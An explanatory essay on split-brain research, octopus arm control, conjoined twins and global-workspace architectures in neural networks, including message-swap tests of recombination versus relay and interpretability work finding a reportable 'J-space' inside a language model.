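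Two of the models that try to explain it assume that both hemispheres must be active before a fast response can start. In a healthy person, a flash on one side activates the other hemisphere through the callosum. In a patient, the hemisphere that saw nothing stays inactive and delays the response, so adding a flash on the other side speeds it up a great deal. If this is right, the requirement that both hemispheres be active would control which actions take effect without giving each part the information held by the others, like the basal ganglia in Redgrave and colleagues' account.

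This is the best evidence from these patients for the organisation view. It is limited because the two hemispheres share a lot that doesn't have to pass through a connection between them. They share a past, including everything the person learned before the operation, and a body that is always in one place. Each can see what the hands are doing and stop a conflict after it has started. The suppression was also unreliable at first, as the shopping patient's hands show. Two AI instances that run the same weights have a shared background, but they may be unable to see each other's actions, and neither can block the other unless a developer has made that possible.

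### Cross-cueing and routes below the cortex

A disconnected hemisphere can learn what the other knows by watching the body, which researchers call cross-cueing. In Schechter's example, the patient's left hand points to the key, and the left hemisphere sees the hand and says "key". The patient may not know why the hand pointed there, or may infer that KEY had been on the screen. Cross-cueing is a sort of broadcast, since both hemispheres can see the action, but the information leaves the brain and comes back through the eyes.

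Funnell and colleagues describe how cross-cueing can look like communication inside the brain. Alan Kingstone and Gazzaniga showed a patient pairs of words, such as "tooth" on one side and "brush" on the other, and asked for a drawing. The patient often drew the combined object, and did so much more often when the paper was visible. Both hemispheres can partly control the same hand, so one could have added to what the other had begun. When the researchers then used pairs whose combined meaning neither word suggests, such as "break" and "fast", the patient never drew the combination.

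Some information does cross below the cortex. In another experiment, the right hemisphere of a patient with a complete cut saw the digit 1 or 2, and the left hemisphere could sometimes name it. This worked only if there were two possible answers and the left hemisphere knew what they were. Even then, the patient could not judge whether digits on the two sides matched. A choice between two known options takes one bit, which a very poor link can carry. "Breakfast" was not on a list of known options, so someone would need both words to find it. In this respect, the hemispheres are like Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist before the merger.

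Brain scans also show that some activity stays coordinated between the hemispheres after a complete cut. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that a visual network and part of the default mode network, which is involved in thinking about oneself and other people, can still span both hemispheres. Loops through the cerebellum are one possible route. But activity can be coordinated without much content passing between the hemispheres, and the patients' failures with words and objects suggest that little content passes by these routes.

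People born without a corpus callosum are less affected than adults who lose it suddenly. Many of them can share touch and other information between the hemispheres, and researchers have found unusual fibre tracts crossing through the midbrain and lower forebrain in some people whose callosum developed abnormally. The brains of people born without a callosum form other connections as they grow, whereas adults who lose it suddenly must rely on the connections that remain.

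### What one centimetre of fibres can do

In 2025 researchers reported on a patient, BT, whose surgeon had meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped when a nearby artery became congested (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). About a centimetre remained at the very back, in the splenium, which mainly connects visual areas. The researchers expected BT's hemispheres to share some visual information and little else.

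*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared BT with three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose surgeons had cut the whole callosum. In some tests, one hemisphere received the information and the other had to answer. For example, an experimenter touched a finger on one hand of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the matching finger on the other hand. The table gives the number of correct answers in these crossed tests.

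| Crossed test | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Indicate on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Copy block patterns with the right hand | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | not tested |
| Make gestures with the left hand on spoken command | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 3 |

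The three patients with complete cuts generally did well when one hemisphere could do the whole task. TJ, for instance, located all 26 touches when answering with the same hand. But when TJ held an object in the left hand, TJ, whose left hemisphere controlled speech, insisted that nothing was there. With the right hand, TJ could not arrange four blocks into a square and blamed poor eyesight, then quickly made most of the patterns with the left. NR did better than the other two on blocks and gestures, perhaps because of practice in rehabilitation or because both hemispheres had those skills before surgery.

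BT passed every test, including touch and language tasks that, according to standard anatomy, need fibres further forward. There were few trials, partly because the researchers stopped when patients became tired or frustrated, and nobody has shown that BT would pass harder tests. Still, BT matched touches between hands correctly ten times out of ten, which is very unlikely to be luck.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned the brains of BT and other patients at rest. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that the study compared four patients with complete cuts and two with partial cuts to 100 healthy people. After complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated. In BT and the other patient with a partial cut,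 who had kept about 62 percent of the callosum, coordination looked nearly normal across the whole brain. CRC 1451's *Project B06* (2025), a summary from the Cologne researchers who took part, concludes that structure and function in the callosum do not correspond strictly.

There are two ways to explain how the mainly visual remnant of the corpus callosum could carry everything else. The brain may have reorganised in the six years after surgery, so that signals from the front travelled to the back, crossed there and returned. Or these indirect routes may have existed all along, and the remnant may have been enough right after surgery. Bekir and colleagues favour reorganisation because an earlier patient with a similar remnant still had trouble sharing touch between the hemispheres two to six months after surgery. But *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity*,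 which compared scans of 22 patients before and after surgery, found no recovery of coordination in the few patients followed for several years. It did find signs that distant regions coordinate through chains of intermediate connections, which both explanations require. Nobody tested BT in the first months after surgery, so we don't know which explanation is right.

Remaining fibres do not always help this much. Funnell and colleagues tested a patient with some intact fibres at both the front and the back of the callosum. For every word pair like "break" and "fast", the patient drew the object that the two words name together, so meaning must have crossed between the hemispheres. Yet the patient could only guess whether two objects on opposite sides had the same colour, size or shape. Bekir and colleagues suggest that full integration requires a minimum number of fibres, and that such patients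 have too few. The location of the fibres probably matters too. AC kept the front half of the callosum, with many more fibres than BT, but still had a divided P3. All four patients in the behavioural study also kept the anterior commissure, a smaller bridge near the front, but NR, TJ and LJ still showed disconnection.

### How thin is the link?

The corpus callosum can be up to 10 centimetres long, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, so a centimetre is about a tenth of it, which agrees with Petrova's figure of about 90 percent removed. *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* cites a total of 170–190 million fibres, while the neuroscientist Michael Miller, who worked on both studies of BT, gives 250 million. A tenth of those totals is 17 to 25 million fibres. This is only a rough estimate because, as Fabri and Polonara (2023) explain, different regions of the callosum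 contain different mixtures of thick and thin fibres.

BT's remaining 10 percent still contains 17 million fibres, which can carry a lot of information. Zheng and Meister estimated that a neuron in the cortex carries about 10 bits a second. If every fibre carried that much and no two carried the same information, BT's remnant could transmit 170 million bits a second. Fibres do duplicate one another, so suppose that only 1 percent of this is usable, which leaves 1.7 million bits a second. An AI instance that writes 50 tokens a second, at 17 bits each, sends at most 850 bits a second to another instance. That is about 2,000 times less, and 85 independent fibres could carry as much.

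BT's case therefore does not show that a link as narrow as text could unify two minds. It is compatible with Sotala and Valpola's guess that a merger would take at least millions of connections. It does count against the idea that integration rises steadily with bandwidth, because BT lost nine tenths of the callosal fibres without any measurable loss of integration. Beyond some point, more connection adds little, as expected on a mixed view in which both organisation and bandwidth matter. That point must lie between zero and roughly a tenth of the callosal fibres, at least when the remaining fibres are in the right place and the brain has had years to adjust.

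BT may also have needed much less information than the remnant could carry. To name a comb in the left hand, the left hemisphere needs to receive only the object's identity, which takes a few bits if the object comes from a short list of household items. Matching a touch on one of five fingers takes less than three bits. Bekir and colleagues similarly suggest that the fibres may transfer abstract concepts rather than raw sensations. These bedside tests cannot show whether BT's two hemispheres exchange millions of bits a second or only the few that the tasks require.

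### One mind or two

Sperry thought the surgery leaves a person with two conscious minds, and this became the textbook view. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged it in 2017. Edward de Haan, who worked on that research, defended the challenge at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. In extensive tests, two patients with complete cuts could not compare pictures across the two halves of the visual field. But they could report, by speaking or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in the field, and often where and what it was. Which hand they used made no difference, even when they felt confident. De Haan concludes that the surgery divides perception but does not necessarily create two agents.

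Miller reported the opposite at the same symposium. Some of the new German patients did a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and they showed no sign of unified control. Bekir and colleagues suspect that the patients in Pinto's experiments used cross-cueing. Differences between patients could also explain the conflict, since they had surgery at different times and may have developed different ways of coping. Corballis (2010) also found that split-brain patients' visual perception across the midline is more intact than the textbook view suggests, especially for elementary features.

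*Visual integration across fixation* proposes that the splenium normally combines the two halves of the visual field quickly and automatically, and that a slow, conscious route survives without it. A patient known as DDC was very poor at matching two pictures on opposite sides of the visual field but felt confident about the answers. When the task forced DDC to work in slow, deliberate steps, DDC could combine information from both sides. A serial stage that can draw on both hemispheres would fit global workspace theory well, but slow steps also give the hemispheres more time to cue each other.

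Schechter accepts that a split-brain patient has two minds, each a centre of conscious agency, but argues that the patient is still one person. She compares the experimenter to a customer who exchanges e-mails with a company. If each reply shows knowledge of only the latest message, different employees are probably answering. If the replies take all the messages into account, the customer cannot tell whether one employee is answering or several who share their notes. Similarly, an experimenter observing from outside cannot tell a single mind from two that share information well.

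Most of these experiments test whether information that reaches one hemisphere can guide a response by the other, not whether the two follow one plan. TJ failed the crossed tests, but nothing suggests that TJ's hands worked against each other in everyday activities. Miller's patients could therefore lack a unified control system in his task and still show considerable unity in daily life, where both hemispheres have information about the situation and usually share the same goals.

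### Koch's prediction

At the symposium, the neuroscientist Christof Koch used the new cases to support integrated information theory. In a healthy person, the system with the highest Φ, the theory's measure of integration, spans both hemispheres. Koch argues that this system's Φ falls as a surgeon cuts through the callosum, and that one mind becomes two when the loss of a few more fibres brings it below the Φ of one hemisphere. BT would still be above that threshold, and the patients with complete cuts would be below it.

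The sharp difference between BT and the others agrees with the prediction. But the theory did not predict that the threshold would lie below a tenth of the fibres, and nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. Other accounts also allow a sudden change. In the neuronal workspace model, for example, the remaining fibres might either carry ignition to the other hemisphere or fail to. The behavioural tests show that BT's hemispheres share information, but two well-connected minds could do that too, so the tests cannot establish how many minds are present.

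Koch adds that BT kept fibres at the back of the brain, where the theory places the main basis of experience. AC, who lost the fibres at the back but kept those at the front, would be a good comparison. If location matters as much as Koch thinks, AC's experience should be more divided than BT's, even though AC has more callosal fibres left. The theory makes no such prediction about unity of action.

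### Octopuses and twins joined at the head

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms. The arms also control much of their own movement. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues showed that an arm disconnected from the brain could still extend almost normally when stimulated. But the brain can also direct an arm towards a goal. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues reported that octopuses could learn to guide one arm through a maze to food that they could see but the arm could not sense until it arrived.

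The arms can also avoid one conflict without help from the brain. Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that the suckers of amputated arms, which normally grip almost anything, did not grip octopus skin, though they did grip a skinned arm. A chemical in the skin apparently prevents the arms from seizing one another. This fixed local rule requires no information about where the other arms are and no selector to intervene. It works for a conflict that is the same every time, but it could not choose between going left and going right.

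Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are the reverse of split-brain patients because they have an extra connection between two brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue links their thalami. Their family and doctors have described each twin reacting to things that only the other could see or feel. The twins nonetheless have different personalities and sometimes argue. Most of this evidence comes from observation and interviews, not controlled experiments, and nobody has measured how much information the bridge carries. But if the descriptions are accurate, two brains can share sensations and still have to work out between them what to do next.

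## Neural networks built with a shared workspace

Engineers can add a workspace to an artificial network and change how much it holds, which nobody can do with a human brain. They can also train two networks that differ only in how their parts communicate, and compare them.

### A few slots in place of all-to-all attention

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, divides its input into positions, such as the tokens of a text or small patches of an image. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from every other. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) replaced these direct links with a small shared memory modelled on global workspace theory.

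They treat each position as a specialist. The shared memory has a few slots, each holding a list of numbers, and at every step the specialists compete to write to them:

new content = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q contains a query from each slot, based on what the slot already holds. K and V contain each specialist's key and value. The better a specialist's key matches a slot's query, the more of its value goes into the slot. Here d is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. In a stricter version, only the few specialists with the best matches may write to the slots. Every specialist then sends its own query to the slots and adds a weighted mix of their contents to its state.

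The shared memory also saves computation. With 1,000 positions, all-to-all attention makes a million comparisons, while writing to and reading from eight slots takes 16,000.

Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in a network of separate modules that had to predict how balls would bounce. The separation score in the table measures how cleanly the network assigned different balls to different modules, and a score of 1 is perfect.

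| Communication between modules | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links between pairs | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Workspace with 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Workspace with 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Workspace with 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Workspace with 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| Workspace with 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Five slots worked best. Two were worse than direct links, presumably because they could not hold enough, and with ten slots most of the advantage was gone. This suggests that more capacity for communication does not always help, but it also shows that a workspace can be too small. The best size probably depends on the task.

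Other gains were smaller. When a transformer had to find a hidden object at the end of a video, it was right 70.8 percent of the time with all-to-all attention and 71.3 percent with a workspace. The margin of error for all-to-all attention was 0.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On a set of Atari games, the workspace raised the median score by 11 to 13 percent.

One comparison suggests that the workspace's organisation itself matters. Goyal and colleagues gave a transformer two rounds of ordinary attention per layer, to match the workspace version's number of communication steps, but it still did clearly worse on a task about the shapes and colours of objects. Erasing the workspace's slots at every layer also slowed learning, so some of the benefit came from keeping content from one layer to the next.

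This workspace has limited capacity and every specialist can read it, but it is not a serial bottleneck, because several specialists write at once and several contents coexist. Each specialist reads a different mix of those contents, and one whose content lost the competition to be written can carry on as before.

The Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model that Huang and Wang (2026) describe in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, has a stricter design in which the shared memory holds one short message at a time. Processors submit messages with a rating of their importance, and the machine compares the messages in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. It then broadcasts that message to all processors. A tournament among 10,000 processors takes only 14 rounds, so choosing one message from many need not be slow if the ratings are reliable.

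### Chaining operations one at a time

A workspace can also pass the result of one operation to the next. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a network that adds by counting. It has an input module that reads a digit, a module that adds one to the value in the workspace, and an output module that outputs the answer. A router sets how far each module's gate opens at each step.

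To add 3 to 2, the router should first open the input gate, which puts 2 in the workspace. It should then open the add-one module's gate three times, which changes the 2 to 3, then 4, then 5. Finally, it should open the output gate. The network keeps only the last digit of each sum, so 9 plus 4 gives 3.

With hand-built modules, the router learned the right sequence for every sum in the test. In a harder version, the network was given images of handwritten digits and had to learn the add-one operation itself. It answered 90 percent of test sums correctly.

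Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen then left some numbers out of training. For example, a network might learn to add any number from 1 to 7 and then be tested on adding 9. The workspace network did better on the missing numbers than a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step), except when adding 8 after training on 1 to 7. The other networks seemed to have memorised answers, because their internal states hardly changed from step to step. The workspace network took longer to reach a confident answer when it had more to add, as expected if it was counting.

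The workspace network had an advantage in this comparison because it was given a hand-built add-one module. The other networks had to learn addition, while its router only had to learn how many times to use the module. The result shows that a serial stage makes it easy to reuse an operation, but not that the stage alone explains the better performance.

The selection also differs from the competition in global workspace theory. The router is given the number of times to add one but not the contents of the workspace, so it follows a learned schedule instead of choosing between rival contents. It mostly opens one gate at a time, so the content goes to the module whose turn it is and not to all of them.

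Exclusive control kept a flaw in the version with handwritten digits from affecting its answers. After giving the answer, the router often kept opening the add-one gate, which filled the workspace with meaningless patterns. The output gate was closed, so these patterns never became answers.

### Swapping one message

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, point out that researchers usually judge such networks by how well they perform and how much worse they get when the workspace is switched off. Neither measure shows what the receiving modules do with a message. Suppose one module tracks who holds each object and another tracks where each person is. The network is asked where the football is and answers "room". The sending module may have named the person who holds the football, leaving the receiver to look up where that person is, which He and Wu call recombination. Or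 it may have sent the finished answer for the receiver to pass on, which they call relay. In both cases, the network answers correctly when the channel is working and fails when it is cut.

To tell them apart, He and Wu built a small language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads only records of who holds what, and another reads only records of who is where. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace. The model goes through four rounds before producing each token of an answer. In each round, the two reading modules search their records, and each of the four modules writes a message. The workspace combines the messages, giving more weight to those that win the competition, and sends the same mixture to every module. The mixture influences what the reading modules search for in the next round. Training rewarded only correct final answers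 and did not specify what the modules should send.

The type of question determines which module answers. The final output stage cannot read the workspace directly, so a broadcast can affect the answer only if the answering module uses it.

The test uses two short stories. In the original story, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital. The donor story puts Bill in the kitchen with the football. He and Wu run the model on the original story and ask where the football is, but replace one message from the module that knows who holds what with the message it wrote for the donor story. There are three possible results:

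- If the receiver ignores the message, the answer is "room", as before.
- If the receiver relays an answer worked out elsewhere, it says "kitchen", which is correct in the donor story.
- If the receiver learns from the message that Bill has the football and looks Bill up in its own records, it says "hospital", which is correct in neither story.

Most earlier swaps could not make this distinction. If Bill were in the hospital in both stories, relay and recombination would both give "hospital".

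He and Wu checked the test on four small networks designed so that it was known in advance where the computation happened. Two could only relay information and two could only recombine it, and the test identified them correctly in all 4,096 cases.

They then trained four copies of the main model, using two random starting points for each of two sets of stories. The copies correctly answered 98 percent of the questions that needed both kinds of record. Switching the workspace off lowered their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one module could answer alone. After the swap, the copies gave the recombined answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without it. They gave the donor story's answer in only 1 percent of cases.

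He and Wu also tested how the message affected the answer. When they left the swapped message in place but restored the receiver's original search of its records, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the altered search, the model gave the same answer as after the full swap, again in 2,047 cases. The broadcast message evidently determined whom the receiver looked up.

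Several receivers should also be able to use a broadcast at once, each in its own way. He and Wu trained another version in which one module stored who held each object, and three others stored each person's location, colour and access rights. Swapping one message made all three receivers give the right recombined answer in 84 percent of cases, up from 3 percent. This comes closer to showing a broadcast in use than the recordings of ignition in people do, because the researchers changed the content and saw each receiver combine it with different information.

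### Ignored and relayed broadcasts

Other trained models with a workspace did not recombine anything. In one design, a single module could read all the records, and the output stage could read the workspace directly. Two models with this design answered all 8,192 test questions correctly. They would have passed a checklist of workspace features, since they had four modules, a competition for access and a broadcast to every module. But the module with all the records worked out the answers alone. Erasing the broadcast changed none of the 2,048 answers that He and Wu checked, and neither did replacing it with a broadcast meant for a different question.

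Relay appeared in one of two models that differed only in their training data. In both, the sending module could read both kinds of record. He and Wu trained one model with the receiver's records scrambled, so that only the sender could work out the answer. At test time, both models had correct records and answered nearly every question. Both failed without the workspace, and the usual swap affected them in the same way. Only the swap with three possible answers showed that one relayed and the other recombined.

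| Model | Correct answers | Correct with the broadcast off | Usual result of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | 98% | 21–27% | Recombined answer (97%) |
| Trained with scrambled records | 99.8% | 9% | Donor story's answer (99.8%) |
| Same design, intact records | 100% | 24% | Recombined answer (100%) |
| One module reads everything | 100% | 100% | Original answer (100%) |

When He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records in only a quarter of the training examples, four further models still relayed in between 428 and 512 of 512 cases. A receiver that is sometimes wrong may therefore learn to stop using its own knowledge altogether. But in four models trained on intact data, the receivers recombined in about 97 percent of cases, even though the sender could read both kinds of record.

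Switching a channel off can also make it look less useful than it is. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the reading modules and trained them with the workspace off half the time. When the workspace was switched off after training, the models got only 22 and 6 fewer answers right out of 512. But swapping a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer, while random changes of the same size did so for only 3 and 2. The models had learned to work without the workspace but still used it when it was available.

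The width of the channel also doesn't distinguish recombination from relay. Each message in the main model is a list of 640 numbers, or about 20,000 bits at the precision used in training, whereas identifying one of four people or one of four places takes only two bits each. Even an exact count of the information that crossed the channel would therefore not distinguish the two.

Relaying one instance's decisions to the others may be enough to make a group of AI instances act as one. If nine instances copy whatever a tenth decides, all ten follow one plan, but what the nine know goes unused. Instances that ignore each other's messages can also appear unified, because copies of one model may reach the same decision independently. If a team acts consistently and fails when its communication link is cut, its members might be combining their knowledge or obeying one member.

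### Combining without competing

To test whether recombination depends on competition for the workspace, He and Wu also trained models that always gave every message the same weight. These models answered as many questions correctly as the main models. Swapping one message had a smaller effect, because each message was only a fifth of the mixture, but swapping the sender's messages in all three rounds that mattered produced the recombined answer just as often.

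Two other models had no shared workspace, and each receiver took what it needed directly from the other modules' messages. Swapping one message produced the recombined answer in 410 of 512 cases in one model and 399 in the other, compared with about 20 without a swap. So receivers can combine a message with their own knowledge without a selecting stage or even a broadcast.

The learned competition between modules was also weak. In an earlier set of four models with the same design, the sending module received on average at least 96 percent of the weight in the round that mattered most. The weights hardly changed with the content, so the models had mainly learned when each module was due to send.

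This counts somewhat against the view that a selection stage is what unifies a system, but it is only evidence about combining information. The model answered one question at a time and never had to choose between rival plans. He and Wu decided in advance which module would answer each type of question, so the experiments do not show whether a network would learn to give one module exclusive control over the output.

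### Language-model agents around a broadcast hub

The modules in these networks are tiny, but Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, applies the same idea to whole language models in a design called Global Workspace Agents. Each agent is a language model with instructions for one role, and all the agents see a shared state containing recent thoughts, any new input, memories retrieved from a database, and a fixed description of the system's character and aims.

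The system works in cycles that Shang calls ticks. An attention agent decides what to look up in long-term memory. A generator agent then proposes several thoughts, and a critic agent scores each from −5 to +5. A meta agent reads the proposals and criticisms and picks a winning thought, which need not have the highest score. The winner joins the shared state. The meta agent also decides whether the system should think for another tick or reply. If it replies, a response agent puts the winning thought into words.

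Shang expects that language models left talking to each other will settle into repetition, and tries to prevent this by adjusting the generator's temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is:

T = T₀ + α e^(−βH)

T₀ is the normal temperature, and α and β set the size and sensitivity of the adjustment. H is an entropy that measures how evenly thinking is spread over clusters of similar thoughts. For example, if T₀ is 0.7, α is 0.5 and β is 1, the temperature rises to 1.2 when all the weight is on one cluster, where H is 0, and to about 0.87 when the weight is spread evenly over three clusters. However, Shang's formula for H measures how clearly the latest thought belongs to one cluster, so a new idea that fits neatly into a different cluster could also look like repetition.

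Shang provides the prompts, algorithm and code, but no experimental results, such as task scores, a comparison with the same agents without the hub, or a count of how often agents contradict one another. The design shows that developers can turn global workspace theory into a working procedure for language models, but not that the procedure improves anything.

It would also be a weak test of unity. The agents do not compete with each other, because the algorithm calls them in a fixed order and all the rival thoughts come from the generator. Conflicting actions can hardly arise either, because only the response agent communicates with the outside world, and only when the meta agent allows it. They could arise if each agent had its own terminal, but the design includes no rule for making an agent stop what it is doing.

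Because the winning thought is ordinary text, a developer could easily adapt He and Wu's test to such a team by replacing the thought with one from another run. This would show whether the agents ignore the new thought, repeat it or combine it with what they know. To test unity of action, the developer would substitute a plan that conflicts with work an agent has already started, then measure how often the agent drops its own plan.

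### Adding a workspace to pretrained models

Most of the networks described so far had a workspace from the start of training. A workspace would be more useful to developers if they could add it to an existing model. Huang and Wang describe one attempt from 2026, the Global Key-Value Workspace of Fountas and colleagues. It selects parts of a language model's cache of intermediate results, writes them to a workspace and broadcasts the result back to all parts of the cache. This improved the models' reasoning, and selecting fewer parts kept much of the improvement with less computation. As with Goyal and colleagues' slots, a moderately narrow workspace gave most of the benefit of a wider one.

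A workspace can also join models that were never trained together. In 2025 Devillers and colleagues connected a vision network to a language network without changing either. They trained only the mappings into and out of a shared workspace, partly by requiring that a representation translated into the other network's form and back match the original. This allowed them to train on unpaired images and texts, so they needed fewer matched pairs. Two copies of one language model already represent things in the same way, so a latent channel between them might not need such mappings.

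Other researchers have changed the transformer itself. In *MANAR*, Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026) replace all-to-all attention with a layer that passes information through a central memory of trainable concepts. *Causal Latent Workspaces for Looped Transformers* (2026) adds a workspace to small language models that run the same block of layers several times. Before each pass, every position can read short summaries of the text up to that position. The researchers tested three collections of text and two sizes of model, up to about 102 million parameters. In all six combinations, the model with a workspace predicted text better than a similar looped model without one. In five, it also beat every other design they tried.

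These results show that a workspace can improve a model's predictions or reasoning, but the improvement could come from recombination, from relay or from having another place to store things. He and Wu's test can help distinguish these explanations because it also works in a pretrained model. They asked Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, who owned something, and then had it look up that person's locker code in a table. Replacing the model's internal representation of the name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Suppressing that representation lowered correct answers only from 100 to 69, so the model had other ways to find the code. Qwen2.5 is an ordinary transformer without an added workspace, and He and Wu suggest inserting one between the parts of a pretrained model as the next step. The same swap could then show whether those parts use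 what the workspace broadcasts.

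## Evidence for a workspace inside a single language model

Researchers built a workspace into most of the networks in the previous section. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that ordinary language models develop something similar on their own during training. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and found that it has a small set of internal representations it can report, reason with and apply to many different tasks, while most of its processing does not use them.

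### The Jacobian lens

A language model processes text layer by layer. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its results to. At the first layer the list holds little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next.

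Every layer can read the residual stream, as it could a workspace, but the stream also carries a great deal of bookkeeping, such as parts of speech and the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a smaller set of representations within it by adapting psychologists' test for conscious access in people, which is whether someone can put the content into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps.

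First, they calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer and position would change the residual stream at the last layer, both at that position and at every later one. The result is a table of sensitivities called a Jacobian matrix. Second, they average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h is the residual stream, ℓ is the layer, and t and t′ are positions in the text. Third, they multiply the residual stream at layer ℓ by this average and turn the result into word scores, as the model itself does after its last layer:

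lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h))

W is the fixed matrix that produces token scores, and norm rescales the numbers. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the current state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average text. The averaging removes effects specific to a single text. For example, a representation of "spider" also makes the model more likely to write "8" in a question about legs, but not in most other texts.

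The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so a sum of enough of them could produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the states that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. J-space is a format for information rather than a separate part of the network. It has readable content from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, where the next token dominates.

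### Swapping one concept for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" vector with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the one that fit the new word 70 percent of the time.

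Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. This suggests that the vector for "ant" did not already contain some of the answer "6", which would have made this relay rather than recombination in He and Wu's terms.

A broadcast should also serve several receivers. The researchers used the same method to replace "France" with "China" for questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Across a wider set of subjects, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space, so either the model handles small numbers elsewhere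 or the lens does not capture them well.

In the clearest test of what J-space controls, the researchers gave the model passages written in Spanish, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question that followed.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
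| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in J-space about equally often in every kind of task, but only some of the tasks depended on it. A model can call a passage French and still continue it in Spanish because generating the next words does not have to depend on J-space. J-space broadcasts its contents, but they are not the only thing that controls what the model does.

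Information can also enter J-space when a task calls for it. Language models track how many characters a line contains to decide where to break it. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a text, these counts did not appear in J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and when they replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the model's answer changed from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not move the line breaks.

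### Removing the contents

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

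Another experiment comes closer to unity of action because it required the model to hold back a response. A sentence implied a country without naming it, for instance by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one task the model had to name the implied country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. In the 1998 simulation of the Stroop task, the workspace likewise mattered most when the network had to override a habit.

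J-space can also hold a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" before the model wrote the line, the line ended with "morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme. In another test, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B. Swapping the representations of "repeat" and "switch" reversed the choice.

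### How widely the network uses J-space

Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons that processes every position separately. In the middle layers, these blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but they do not give this extra amplification to the directions in which single neurons write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as ordinary patterns.

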